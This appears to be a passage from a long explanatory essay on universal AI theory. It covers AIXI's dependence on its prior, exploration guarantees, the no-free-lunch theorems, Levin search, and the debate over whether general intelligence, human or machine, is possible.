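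They found another bad prior for agents with a finite lifetime. The machine scrambles the agent's actions with every possible string of bits, so that on average no action makes any difference. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. This prior is easier to dismiss, because every program on the machine must be longer in bits than the agent's lifetime is in steps, and the result fails if the lifetime is extended without changing the machine.

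The dogmatic AIXI has the same goal and method as any other AIXI, but its domain may shrink to the environments where the prescribed policy happens to do well. "Universal" describes the environments an agent considers possible and does not guarantee that it will act flexibly in them.

A single observation could still change this agent's behaviour, whereas none would teach Deep Blue to move its pawns sideways. If someone forced AIXI to pull the right arm once and it received a reward of 0.9, that would refute the special environment, and AIXI could start using the better arm.

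### Good enough, and how to do better

Even a sensible prior cannot make AIXI approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau proved this in 2010 for all universal priors, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives a version of the proof. In one state, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 every turn, while an exploratory action leads into a long stretch with almost no reward. If AIXI kept exploring, it would learn to expect very little reward from exploring, so at some point it stops.

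Another environment is identical up to that point, but from then on exploring would bring more reward. AIXI has seen the same history in both, so it keeps taking the safe action, and its expected value stays 0.5 below the best achievable. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". AIXI learns to predict the value of what it is doing, but it may never learn the value of actions it doesn't take.

One exception is an agent that cares only about its next reward. Leike and Hutter note that it does succeed at predicting sequences, since no threat of later punishment can deter it. Such an agent would also never give up reward now for a larger reward later.

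Another exception is the class of ergodic decision processes with finitely many states. In these, the next observation depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get back to any state, so no mistake is permanent. An agent whose prior contains only such environments eventually acts optimally if it looks further and further ahead over time, because the fixed number of turns it needs to explore everything becomes a negligible part of the future it cares about. Leike points out that a dogmatic prior can still trap the agent if its horizon is fixed. The agent is also not universal, because its prior excludes every environment with an irreversible loss.

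Another repair keeps the broad prior but changes how the agent explores. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that were the true one, and then picks again. With the dogmatic prior from the bandit, about one pick in a hundred would be an environment without the extra threat of hell. Eventually one of these environments would favour the right arm, and the agent would pull it and learn from the reward that the threat was false. Leike proved that the expected gap between this agent and an optimal one shrinks to zero in every environment in its class.

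Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) instead explores for whole periods whenever the agent expects to learn enough by doing so. Its average performance over time approaches the optimum, whichever reference machine defines the prior.

Both repairs can be dangerous. Suppose one of two doors leads to full reward forever and the other to none, and the agent can't tell which is which. Whatever it does, it will do terribly in one of the two possible arrangements. An agent that must become optimal in every environment has to try doors like these, because they might lead to high reward. BayesExp may have to take actions that it estimates are very likely to be disastrous.

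This still satisfies the guarantees, because once an agent has fallen into a trap where every action is equally bad, whatever it does next is optimal. The guarantees also don't cover any finite period, so an agent can behave badly for a million years and still satisfy them. Leike shows that Thompson sampling's average loss per turn does go to zero if the environment always allows recovery from mistakes and the discounting meets some conditions. Where mistakes can be permanent, AIXI's reluctance to explore may be the wiser policy, depending on what exploring would lead to.

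### What remains of AIXI's optimality

The early claims for AIXI were stronger than these results support. Hutter's 2005 book expected it to be "universally optimal". AIXI was by definition the most intelligent agent possible under Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure of intelligence. In 2012, Hutter still argued that AIXI could learn any learnable task, probably better than any other unbiased agent. He also argued that its definition was complete and essentially unique.

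Part of the support for AIXI came from a proof that it is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But every policy has this property. Leike and Hutter proved this by constructing, for any policy and any rival, an environment that favours the policy. When the two first choose different actions, the environment starts giving full reward forever to the favoured policy and none to the rival, so the rival does worse in at least one environment.

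Hutter also proved that a variant of AIXI eventually does as well as an agent that knew its environment from the start. The proof applies only to classes of environments in which some agent can do this, and the example of the two doors shows that the class of all computable environments is not one of them. The remaining result was that AIXI gets the maximal score, but that score depends on the reference machine. Leike concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence until someone finds a new argument for its optimality. According to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function, objective guarantees are still difficult to prove for agents meant to succeed across so many environments.

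Genewein and colleagues now state the claim more carefully. They say that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior, though AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. This is correct, and it also holds for the AIXI whose prior makes it avoid the right arm.

### An agent outside its own world

AIXI is also impossible to run. Leike proved that it is not even limit-computable, although Hutter had described it that way in 2012. An agent is limit-computable if a program could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right action, even with no signal that it had done so. Versions of AIXI that come within any chosen margin of its expected reward are limit-computable.

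AIXI's hypotheses include only computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable, so it cannot represent itself as part of the world or another AIXI as part of its surroundings. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating them. A real machine is part of the world it acts in, so its computations obey the laws of physics, and events can change or destroy the program that chooses its actions.

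The most direct remedy is to treat the actions as part of the same sequence as the observations and rewards, so the agent predicts both with the same programs. Wyeth and Hutter call this agent joint AIXI and examine it in a very simple environment, where the reward is 1 when the agent outputs 1 and 0 when it outputs 0. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the predictor never comes to assign this rule a reliably high probability, although a human would notice the rule at once.

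This problem arises only when an adversary chooses the actions, in an order that no program could generate, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. A standard correction, which makes the predictor's probabilities add up to one, also solves the problem for deterministic environments. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would behave well in practice.

Reflective oracles offer a more complete solution. These are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used one to build a version of AIXI that belongs to its own class of environments. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, so this version is in one respect closer to a real algorithm than the original. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of it, but it still assumes unlimited computing power, and they do not know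 how it would approach improving itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further and gives the agent beliefs about whole universes that contain it. The agent predicts its own actions along with everything else, which can change what it chooses. In one example, two copies of an AI play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent that considers itself separate from the world defects, but an embedded agent can treat its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do, and so cooperate.

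A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, because similar agents can share much of their code. A prior that favours simple universes therefore inclines the agent to expect others to resemble it. Meulemans and colleagues regard this as a principled reason for cooperation. It also means that the agent's social behaviour depends partly on its prior, which is set before it encounters any other agent.

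### Universal agents with other methods

AIXI plans by searching through every possible future. Self-AIXI, a universal agent that Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead learns a model of its own behaviour as well as a model of its environment. It uses both models to estimate how well things would go if it took each available action and then behaved as it usually does. It takes the action with the highest estimate, without searching through later actions. As its choices improve, it learns to predict those better choices, which improves its estimates.

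*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent, AIQI, that also does without a model of the environment. AIQI uses its record of past actions and rewards to directly predict the discounted reward that each action would bring over a fixed number of future turns. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee proved that in the long run it comes within any chosen margin of optimal behaviour. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount of 0.95 per turn, their conditions require predictions over at least 149 turns and a random action no more than once in 2,000 turns.

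AIQI meets this standard largely because it sometimes acts at random. Lattimore and Hutter had already shown that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can meet it for small margins. In the bandit, AIQI would pull the right arm about once in 4,000 turns even if its predictions always favoured the left. Kim and Lee also used random exploration to repair the theory of Self-AIXI, whose original proof of optimality relied on unjustified assumptions.

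Both proofs require a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent must start with some belief in the correct hypothesis. This condition is hard for AIQI to meet because the rewards it predicts depend on its own future behaviour, which depends on its predictions. Reflective oracles can satisfy the condition in theory. The guarantees also apply only in the long run, so they don't keep an agent out of traps.

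With those reservations, an agent can use different methods to behave near-optimally across a universal class of environments. It can learn a model of the world and itself, or use no model of the world at all. But the methods differ in what they can learn from a record of another agent's behaviour. If any agent could learn to act optimally from such a record, AIXI could too. AIQI may fail, because it learns how well actions turned out for the other agent, whose later choices may have been poor.

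### From AIXI to trained predictors

AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, limits the length and running time of the programs it considers, and uses only those it can prove do not overstate their expected reward. Leike found a reference machine on which this safeguard stops AIXItl from doing anything. On that machine, AIXItl would have to prove that its own system of arithmetic is consistent before it could verify even one program, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof if the system is consistent.

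A more practical approximation is MC-AIXI, which Joel Veness and colleagues described in 2011 and which was later evaluated with the AIQ test. It replaces the mixture of all programs with a fast data-compression method that predicts the next input from recent history. It samples possible futures instead of searching all of them, using a technique that had recently worked well in computer Go. Hutter reported that the same agent learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules or any other specialised knowledge. These are small problems by today's standards.

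More computing power alone would not have taken this approach far because, according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force approximations need rapidly growing resources for each steady gain in intelligence. They also say that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, though they see a connection between AIXI and the way companies train large language models.

During training, a model assigns probabilities to what comes next, and its penalty is larger the less probability it gave to the correct continuation. If the training sequences came from randomly generated programs, with short programs more common, the predictor with the lowest average penalty would be the universal mixture of programs that AIXI relies on. A large enough network, trained well enough on such data, should come close to it.

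Genewein and colleagues extend this reasoning to ordinary training on internet text. The text comes from a huge variety of processes, and a network that predicts all of it well has to find many of the regularities in those processes. They suggest viewing this training as universal prediction with limited resources. Self-AIXI and AIQI strengthen the argument, because they show that a good enough predictor can do most of the planning. Developers could then add explicit search and decision-making to the predictor.

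The paper calls these arguments neither complete nor conclusive. Current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning, and it is unclear how far reinforcement learning teaches them to plan internally. Internet text is also not a sample of random programs. A trained network's predictions in a new situation depend on its data and design, and need not resemble those of a universal prior.

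Genewein and colleagues suggest that training on as much data from interesting sources as possible may be the practical way to settle the choice of reference machine. This would probably produce a more useful prior than an arbitrary machine, but the prior would then depend on the choice of data. If nearly every departure from some routine in the training data ended in disaster, a network would learn to expect disaster from leaving it, and an agent that relied on the network's predictions might never leave the routine to test them.

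## Whether one general method can match many specialised ones

AIXI needs a prior because past observations alone do not determine what will happen next. Similarly, a search method can beat blind guessing on average only if some problems are likelier than others. The "no free lunch" theorems formalise this point about search. They rule out much less than a general optimiser, though writers on AI often cite them as proof that one is impossible.

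### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied black-box search, where an algorithm tries points one at a time and learns the value of each. The problem is a function f that gives each of finitely many points one of finitely many values. The algorithm knows nothing about f except the values it has seen, and it never tries the same point twice. Its performance depends only on the values it finds in its first m tries, so computing time doesn't count.

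Their first theorem is that for any two such algorithms a and b, any m, and any sequence of values y,

Σ_f P(y | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(y | f, m, b),

where the sum runs over all possible functions and counts each of them equally. Any score based on the values found therefore has the same average for both algorithms. An algorithm that looks for a peak by climbing does no better than one that descends, and neither does better than picking points at random.

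The smallest interesting case has three points, A, B and C, and two values, 0 and 1, so there are eight possible functions assigning a value to each point. Suppose the aim is to find a 1. One search always tries A, then B, then C. An adaptive search starts at C, then tries A if it found a 0 or B if it found a 1.

| Values at A, B, C | Found by the fixed search, in order | Found by the adaptive search, in order |
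|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Both searches produce the same eight sequences, though for different functions. Seven of the functions have a 1 somewhere. Each search finds a 1 on the first try for four of them, on the second for two and on the third for one, an average of 11/7, or about 1.57 tries. A cleverer rule could not improve on this, because whatever values a search has found so far, half of the functions that fit them have a 1 at any given untried point.

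The theorem therefore rules out a black-box method that beats the others on average over all functions. Specialised methods also do no better than random search on that average. The theorem does not cover methods that use the inner structure of a problem, such as branch and bound, which discards whole groups of options by reasoning about partial solutions. Wolpert and Macready also point out that, even when two algorithms have equal averages, one may beat the other by a wide margin on a few functions and lose only slightly on many.

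### When some functions are likelier than others

Suppose the three points lie in a row and the values change at most once along the row, which excludes 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1. A search that finds a 0 at A should skip to C, because a 1 at B would mean a 1 at C too. Over the five remaining functions that contain a 1, the order A, C, B takes 1.4 tries on average and the order A, B, C takes 1.6. On the two excluded functions, A, C, B takes 2 tries on average and A, B, C takes 1.5. Over all seven functions, each order takes 11 tries in total, as the theorem requires.

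Two methods can perform equally well even when some functions are more likely than others. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint proved that all algorithms tie on every measure if and only if rearranging a function's values never changes its probability. For example, if each function assigns 0 or 1 to each of three inputs, a tie requires the three functions with a single 1 to be equally likely, but each could be ten times as likely as a function with two 1s.

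Few sets of equally likely functions satisfy this condition. In the three-point case, only 15 of the 255 possible sets do, and with four points, only 31 of 65,535. Igel and Toussaint also show that limiting how sharply a function can change between neighbouring points breaks the condition, and they consider such limits realistic.

The uniform average mostly covers functions with no pattern. According to a bound in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), at most about one in a thousand strings of a given length can be compressed by 11 or more bits. Nobody expects real problems to look like a random sample of these functions.

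Wolpert and Macready anticipated this reply. They accept that real problems have structure, but they argue that this alone is no reason to prefer one algorithm, because someone has to know what the structure is and build it into the algorithm. If all we know about the three points is that they follow some pattern, we can't tell whether to skip B. A method meant for every domain therefore needs a default assumption, and for AIXI this is simplicity.

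Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter proved in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) that some search methods beat others when simpler functions are more likely, provided there are enough points to search. But the advantage is limited, because some simple functions are very hard to search. For example, if a function is 1 at a single point out of a million and 0 everywhere else, about 20 bits are enough to specify where the 1 is, while a random pattern of zeros and ones would take about a million bits. Yet if the 1 is equally likely to be anywhere, every method needs about 500,000 tries on average to find it, because the zeros give no clue to its location.

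Because of such functions, the expected number of tries grows in proportion to the number of points, whatever the method. Everitt and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, since the constant of proportionality may be tiny. For an algorithm of 100 bits, their bound is of the order of 2^(−100). They also contrast search with sequence prediction and supervised learning, where methods based on a simplicity prior are, in a certain sense, theoretically optimal. A predictor sees what comes next whether or not it guessed correctly, but a searcher learns only about the points it tries. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) also treats the simplicity prior as a more reasonable choice than the uniform distribution.

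### Running every program at once

Many problems are fully described and have answers that are quick to check. For example, the factors of a large number may be hard to find, but anyone can multiply them to check them. For such problems, Leonid Levin described a universal search in 1973 that is slower than the best specialised program by at most a constant factor.

*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a non-technical guide, introduces Levin search with an example of two programs. If we don't know which is faster, we can run both in parallel and stop when one gives the answer, which takes at most about twice as long as running the faster program alone. Levin search does the same with all programs. It gives a program of l bits a 2^(−l) share of the computing time, checks every output, and stops at the first correct one. If a program of l bits would take time T to find and check the answer, Levin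 search takes at most 2^l × T. The factor 2^l depends on the program's length and does not grow with the size of the problem.

The factor can be enormous. Suppose the best program would take one second. If it is 10 bits long, Levin search takes up to 17 minutes. At 20 bits the limit is 12 days, and at 50 bits, about six characters of text, it is 36 million years. A one-kilobyte program has 8,000 bits, so the factor is about 10^2408.

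This also explains why Levin search does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorem. In the example with a million points, a program that prints the right location is about 20 bits long, so Levin search may take about a million times as long as that program, which is no better than trying every point.

Hutter (2002) reduced the factor to 5 in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*. His algorithm spends a tenth of its time searching for proofs that some program solves the problem within a stated time limit. It spends another tenth calculating these limits and the rest running the program with the shortest limit found so far. On large enough problems, it takes about five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof, if the limit is quick to calculate.

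Most of the overhead has moved into a constant number of steps, added once per problem. If the proof is 1,000 bits long, Hutter's bound on this constant is about 10^303 steps, excluding the time to check each proof. The algorithm also excludes programs that work well if no one can prove that they do. Computational Complexity (2003), a blog on theoretical computer science, gives the example of a good method for factoring numbers that has no proof of correctness or speed. Unlike Hutter's algorithm, Levin search would eventually use such a method.

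Achille and Soatto explain in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) how learning can reduce Levin's factor. The exponent is the number of bits the search has to guess, and experience with earlier tasks can supply some of them. If the best program is 100 bits long and experience supplies 80 of them, the factor falls from about 10^30 to about a million. In their theory, the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the amount of information the training data shares with the solution. In an experiment reported in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, reusing earlier solutions made universal search 1,000 times faster, equivalent to saving about ten bits.

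Achille and Soatto extend Levin's guarantee to language models that reason step by step, but only for tasks with a checker or a known reward. They also prove that the complexity of the data's source limits the speed-up from training, so a model learns little from a very simple source. A model with unlimited computing power would not need to learn, because it could solve every such task by brute force. They compare such a model to a savant, and argue that measures of intelligence should count time as well as success.

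A universal search can favour familiar problems and still work on the rest. It could divide half of its computing time equally among a thousand known specialist programs and use the other half for Levin search. Each specialist would run 2,000 times slower than it would alone, but Levin search would take only twice as long.

### Choosing among methods

Algorithm selection saves time by examining a problem and running only the method that seems to suit it. Suppose each of two programs takes one second on its own kind of problem and 100 seconds on the other kind, and both kinds are equally common. Always using the same program takes 50.5 seconds on average. A selector that chooses correctly 90% of the time takes 10.9 seconds, but running both programs in parallel takes 2. With a hundred programs, each suited to a different kind of problem, running them all takes 100 seconds, while the selector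 still takes 10.9. Selection is therefore most useful when there are many methods to choose from.

A selector together with its methods is an algorithm, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies to it too. Wolpert and Macready also warn against staying with whichever method has done best so far on a problem, because doing so makes sense only given assumptions about how the methods relate to each other and to the function. In the uniform three-point case, a good result on the first try doesn't help predict the second.

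Some problems need several methods at once. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 LessWrong post by the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, started a discussion of such problems. One commenter pointed out that an optimal algorithm already exists for combining several predictors of the same thing. Combining skills from different areas is harder. Separate experts can advise someone planning an expedition like Columbus's on winning royal support, inspecting the ships and testing the crew, but the planner still has to decide how much time to spend on each.

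In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose a system of this kind, built from small language models. A front-end model would split up a question about a new drug, send the parts to a legal model and a biochemistry model, and have them reconcile their findings. Only the relevant models would run, so they expect the system to use far less energy than one giant model. But the front-end model would itself be general-purpose, because it would need enough knowledge of every field to choose the right specialised models.

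### The case for specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv make the most direct recent case for specialised AI. They take the no-free-lunch theorem to mean that no single general-purpose algorithm works best for every problem, and conclude that true generality is not feasible. But a system can be general without being the best at everything, and the theorem does not limit how close such a system can come to the best on problems that have some structure.

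Goldfeder and colleagues then restate the point in terms of energy. If a system spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better. This argument is separate from the theorem, which ignores the resources that computing uses. It holds if the system divides its energy equally, but the shares can be unequal. The first task could get half, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on. A specialist with the same total energy would then have only twice as much for the first task. Tasks far down the list would get almost nothing, so a finite system can't be good at everything, but it may still be good at everything people care about.

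The energy argument also treats the tasks as unrelated. Suppose each of 1,000 tasks takes 10 units of training, 9 of which teach things common to all the tasks. Training 1,000 specialists takes 10,000 units, while a single system that learns the common part once needs only 1,009. A specialist that got all 1,009 units for one task would probably still do that task better than the single system. The better approach depends on whether the goal is the best possible result on one task or good results on many.

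Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. They emphasise the opposite effect, negative transfer, where tasks compete for a network's limited capacity or push its weights in opposite directions. For example, one task might go best when a certain weight is 1 and another when it is −1. If both matter equally, training may leave the weight near 0, which suits neither. A network with a second weight and some way to tell the tasks apart could avoid this compromise, so how much negative transfer harms performance depends on the network's size and design.

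Some large models are designed so that a router selects a subset of their parameters for each input. Goldfeder and colleagues regard this as an admission that specialisation works better than using the same parameters for everything. The design is good evidence that a general system benefits from specialised parts, but it doesn't show that the whole system would perform worse than a separate specialist.

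They predict that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry will not match a specialist at folding proteins "unless it internally recovers specialization". This exception makes the prediction hard to test, because if a general system did match the specialist, one could always say that it had specialised internally.

They also point out that even fairly simple classes of planning problems become intractable in the worst case, and that a specialist can avoid this by handling only a restricted set of environments and goals. This is a good reason to doubt that any planner could be fast on every problem. But a general planner need not be slow on an easy problem just because it also accepts hard ones. Levin search's running time depends on the best program for the problem at hand, and its generality adds a constant factor.

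The main practical example given for specialisation is AlphaFold, which made large gains in predicting protein shapes with an architecture and training designed for that task. It shows how much specialisation can achieve, but a fair comparison would need a general system with the same data and computing power.

Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that methods that scale with computing power tend to beat those based on expert knowledge. Goldfeder and colleagues agree, and they reconcile this with AlphaFold's success by distinguishing expert knowledge from focus. In future, engineers may need to know less about proteins to build such a system, but it will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. AlphaZero fits this distinction well, since one training procedure worked for chess, shogi and Go, but each game had its own network.

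Genewein and colleagues say that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on one benchmark but loses as the set of tasks broadens, which seems to favour the generalist. They add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a model's architecture and training algorithm, using the average score over a whole lifetime.

Suppose a specialist scores 0.95 on its own task and 0.1 on any other, while a generalist scores 0.7 on everything. The specialist leads on its own task, but its average over two tasks is only 0.525. A team with a specialist for every task would average 0.95. The generalist is most useful for tasks that don't have a specialist yet. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so its guarantee does not refute the argument from finite resources.

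### One compact method or many narrow ones

A general system might itself be a collection of narrow ones. The LessWrong post *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* compares two hypotheses: that general intelligence is compact, meaning a single optimiser not made of narrower ones can work efficiently across real-world domains, or that it is an ensemble, which works by choosing, creating and combining narrow optimisers. The post does not count AIXI as compact even though its equation is short, because "compact" here does not refer to the length of a description.

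The author leans towards the ensemble hypothesis, mainly because of evidence from the brain. Damage to one area can leave people unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise objects, and in very rare cases the reverse happens. Babies of six months distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. But the visual cortex of people born blind takes on other tasks, such as reading braille, so a single learning process could be building many of the specialised circuits.

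A commenter on the post suggested three possibilities: a system could apply one unchanging process to everything, build special-purpose processes as it needs them, or rely on a limited stock of existing ones. The author replied that the ensemble hypothesis was meant to describe a system that builds new processes. This difference matters for the claim about narrow minds because a system with a limited stock can use several methods and still be unable to cope with a new problem.

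How such a system improves also depends on its design. If it uses one compact method, improving that method helps in every domain. If it builds specialised processes, getting better at building them mainly lets it learn new domains faster. The post concludes that AI progress would probably be much slower in the second case. The commenter was less sure, because even a system with one compact method needs specific knowledge that doesn't transfer, just as learning chess positions doesn't make someone better at Go.

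The post also argues from the no-free-lunch theorems that the less structure there is to exploit in the world, the more a general intelligence should look like a collection of narrow methods. The commenter answered with two imaginary landscapes, a broad hill covered in random bumps and a flat plain with a hundred tall spikes. One simple method suits the hill, but each spike on the plain needs separate treatment, even though the plain has a great deal of structure to exploit. The amount of structure therefore doesn't determine how many methods are needed.

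Armstrong's post raises a more basic doubt, that a generalist might be far weaker than a specialist built with the same effort. He imagined minds with social, spatial and scientific intelligence, each scored from 0 to 100, and defined a mind's power as the product of the three scores. Suppose minds with scores of (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all take the same effort to build. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the most specialised mind is the most powerful.

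Armstrong also supposed that different kinds of intelligence are hard to combine. If joining (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) gives only (21, 21, 5), the combination has a power of 2,205, less than either had alone. This conclusion depends on numbers he invented only to show what a lack of general intelligence could look like. If the same effort could produce a generalist with (14, 14, 14), its power would be 2,744, more than either specialist's.

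Wei Dai, another writer on LessWrong, replied with an argument from evolution. Humans can become chemical engineers or programmers, although evolution never produced a species specialised for either. This suggests that building a general mind and letting it specialise is an effective strategy. Armstrong doubted that evolution is a good guide to AI, and thought that a minimum of understanding and planning might achieve a lot. But he remained convinced that general intelligence was possible.

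### General-purpose models against specialists

In 2014, Armstrong could point out that programs had mastered chess and the quiz show Jeopardy! without general intelligence, while general AI had made very little progress. This part of his argument is now out of date. Genewein and colleagues list several recent achievements of frontier AI systems:

- a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluids, can blow up in finite time
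- a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups
- the translation of Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks
- the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft patches

Someone can check the result of each of these tasks by using a proof checker, running the software or trying the attack. Universal search's guarantee applies to problems of this kind, and Achille and Soatto expect learning to save the most time on them. The list is also largely consistent with Belova and colleagues' view that current language models reason deeply only in areas such as mathematics and coding, which already have rigorous abstractions. One exception on Genewein and colleagues' list is a group of AI agents that proposed new uses for existing drugs.

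Specialised tools can still be very useful in mathematics. Belova and colleagues give the example of AlphaGeometry, which solves Olympiad-level geometry problems by combining a learned model with a deduction engine built for geometry. General and specialised systems can also be combined, because a general model can learn to use a specialised engine.

The list by Genewein and colleagues is good evidence that frontier systems can do well in fields that experts have studied closely, but it does not show how they compare with specialised systems that had the same data and computing power. Belova and colleagues point out that specialised systems have outperformed generalist approaches on some narrow, hard scientific problems.

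## Whether human intelligence is general

Wei Dai assumed in the argument from evolution that humans are generalists, and nearly everyone who contrasts narrow machines with general minds assumes the same. If humans are specialised too, they can no longer serve as the usual example of a general mind, and the claim would have to rest on AIXI or on machines that nobody has built.

### The exchange of December 2025

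Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast in December 2025 that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he objected that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and its generality is "simply an illusion". He had said much the same in an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, calling AGI "kind of a misnomer" and preferring the term "Advanced Machine Intelligence" (AMI).

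LeCun's main example was chess. He said humans are terrible at it compared with machines because they explore the tree of possible moves slowly and can't hold much of it in memory. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers mastered calculus decades ago but robots still can't do what any cat can, so how hard a task feels to people is a poor guide to how hard it is.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests. But he argued that the architecture of a general system can, in the Turing-machine sense, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He wrote that brains and AI foundation models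 are approximate Turing machines. He also found it amazing that humans had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

LeCun and Hassabis were partly measuring different things. LeCun's example is about how well humans do at one task, while Hassabis's examples are about how many different things they can do. Both could be right, because a mind could be mediocre by machine standards at an enormous range of tasks.

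### Is Magnus Carlsen good at chess?

LeCun and his co-authors answered Hassabis and Musk in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They say they are not confusing the two terms, because humans have neither kind of intelligence. Humans can't act well in all computable environments or adapt to every computable task.

Goldfeder and colleagues think people call humans general for two reasons. An educated adult can do many broadly useful things, such as planning, moving about and reasoning abstractly. Humans can also specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to medicine. Goldfeder and colleagues object that both arguments are circular, because people define generality by what humans do and then hold humans up as the model of it.

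They use Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, as their test case. He represents the furthest humans have adapted to chess, yet the best programs play far better, and writing such a program is no longer very difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. They argue that if even the best adaptation leaves a human far behind an ordinary computer, humans did not evolve to adapt to tasks like this one. Some animals also do things at a high level that humans can't, such as echolocation.

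The example shows that humans play chess far below the best possible level. It is weaker evidence that human adaptation is narrow, because Carlsen also understands a wide range of everyday concepts, finds his way around cities and could learn a new chess variant in a minute.

Goldfeder and colleagues also make a broader argument that doesn't depend on chess. They argue that the space of possible functions is so vast that a mind with finite memory, time and attention can represent only a tiny fraction of it, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Arithmetic supports the first claim. Suppose a task requires the right yes-or-no verdict for every combination of answers to 50 yes-or-no questions. There are 2^50 combinations, so storing an arbitrary set of verdicts takes about 140 terabytes. With 100 questions, it takes over a million billion times as much.

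But this is true of every finite machine, including any superintelligence, and most of those functions have no pattern to learn. The argument is therefore little help in comparing humans with other possible minds.

### What a person can do with pen and paper

Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines has a sound basis. Alan Turing modelled his machine on a clerk who calculates by hand. At each step the machine reads a symbol, looks up a rule, writes a symbol and moves one square along a tape. Anyone who can follow written instructions can do this with a pencil. With unlimited paper and time, a person could therefore run any program, including one that beats Carlsen at chess.

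Working through a chess program's search by hand would take a person a very long time. Suppose the program examines 100 million positions a second, roughly Deep Blue's speed, and the person needs one minute for each position. One second of the program's search would take the person about 190 years, and three minutes would take about 34,000. Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology, makes this objection in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He says that all computation is equivalent if one ignores time and memory, but that in the real world time can be a matter of life and death. He goes on to claim that only a similar physical substrate can produce an equivalent way of thinking, but that doesn't follow, since two quite different machines may both be fast enough for the task.

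This argument also relies on memory outside the person. The clerk can run any program with the paper but soon loses track without it. Most people can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, though they could do it on paper with the method they learned at school.

A more serious gap is that the clerk, like any laptop, still needs to get the right program from somewhere. A patient clerk could look for it using Levin search, but if running and checking the right program took one minute by hand, the search could take two years for a 20-bit program and about two billion years for a 50-bit one. A person who solves a new problem in an afternoon is relying on something that isn't part of the Turing-machine argument.

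No program can learn everything computable, however much time, memory and data it has. Given any program that always guesses the next digit in a sequence of zeros and ones, a second program can run the first and output the opposite of each guess. The resulting sequence is computable, but the first program gets every digit wrong. If a brain works like a computer program, some sequence would defeat it too. AIXI avoids this problem only because it isn't computable. The second program contains a copy of the first, however, so a capable learner might still master everything much simpler than itself.

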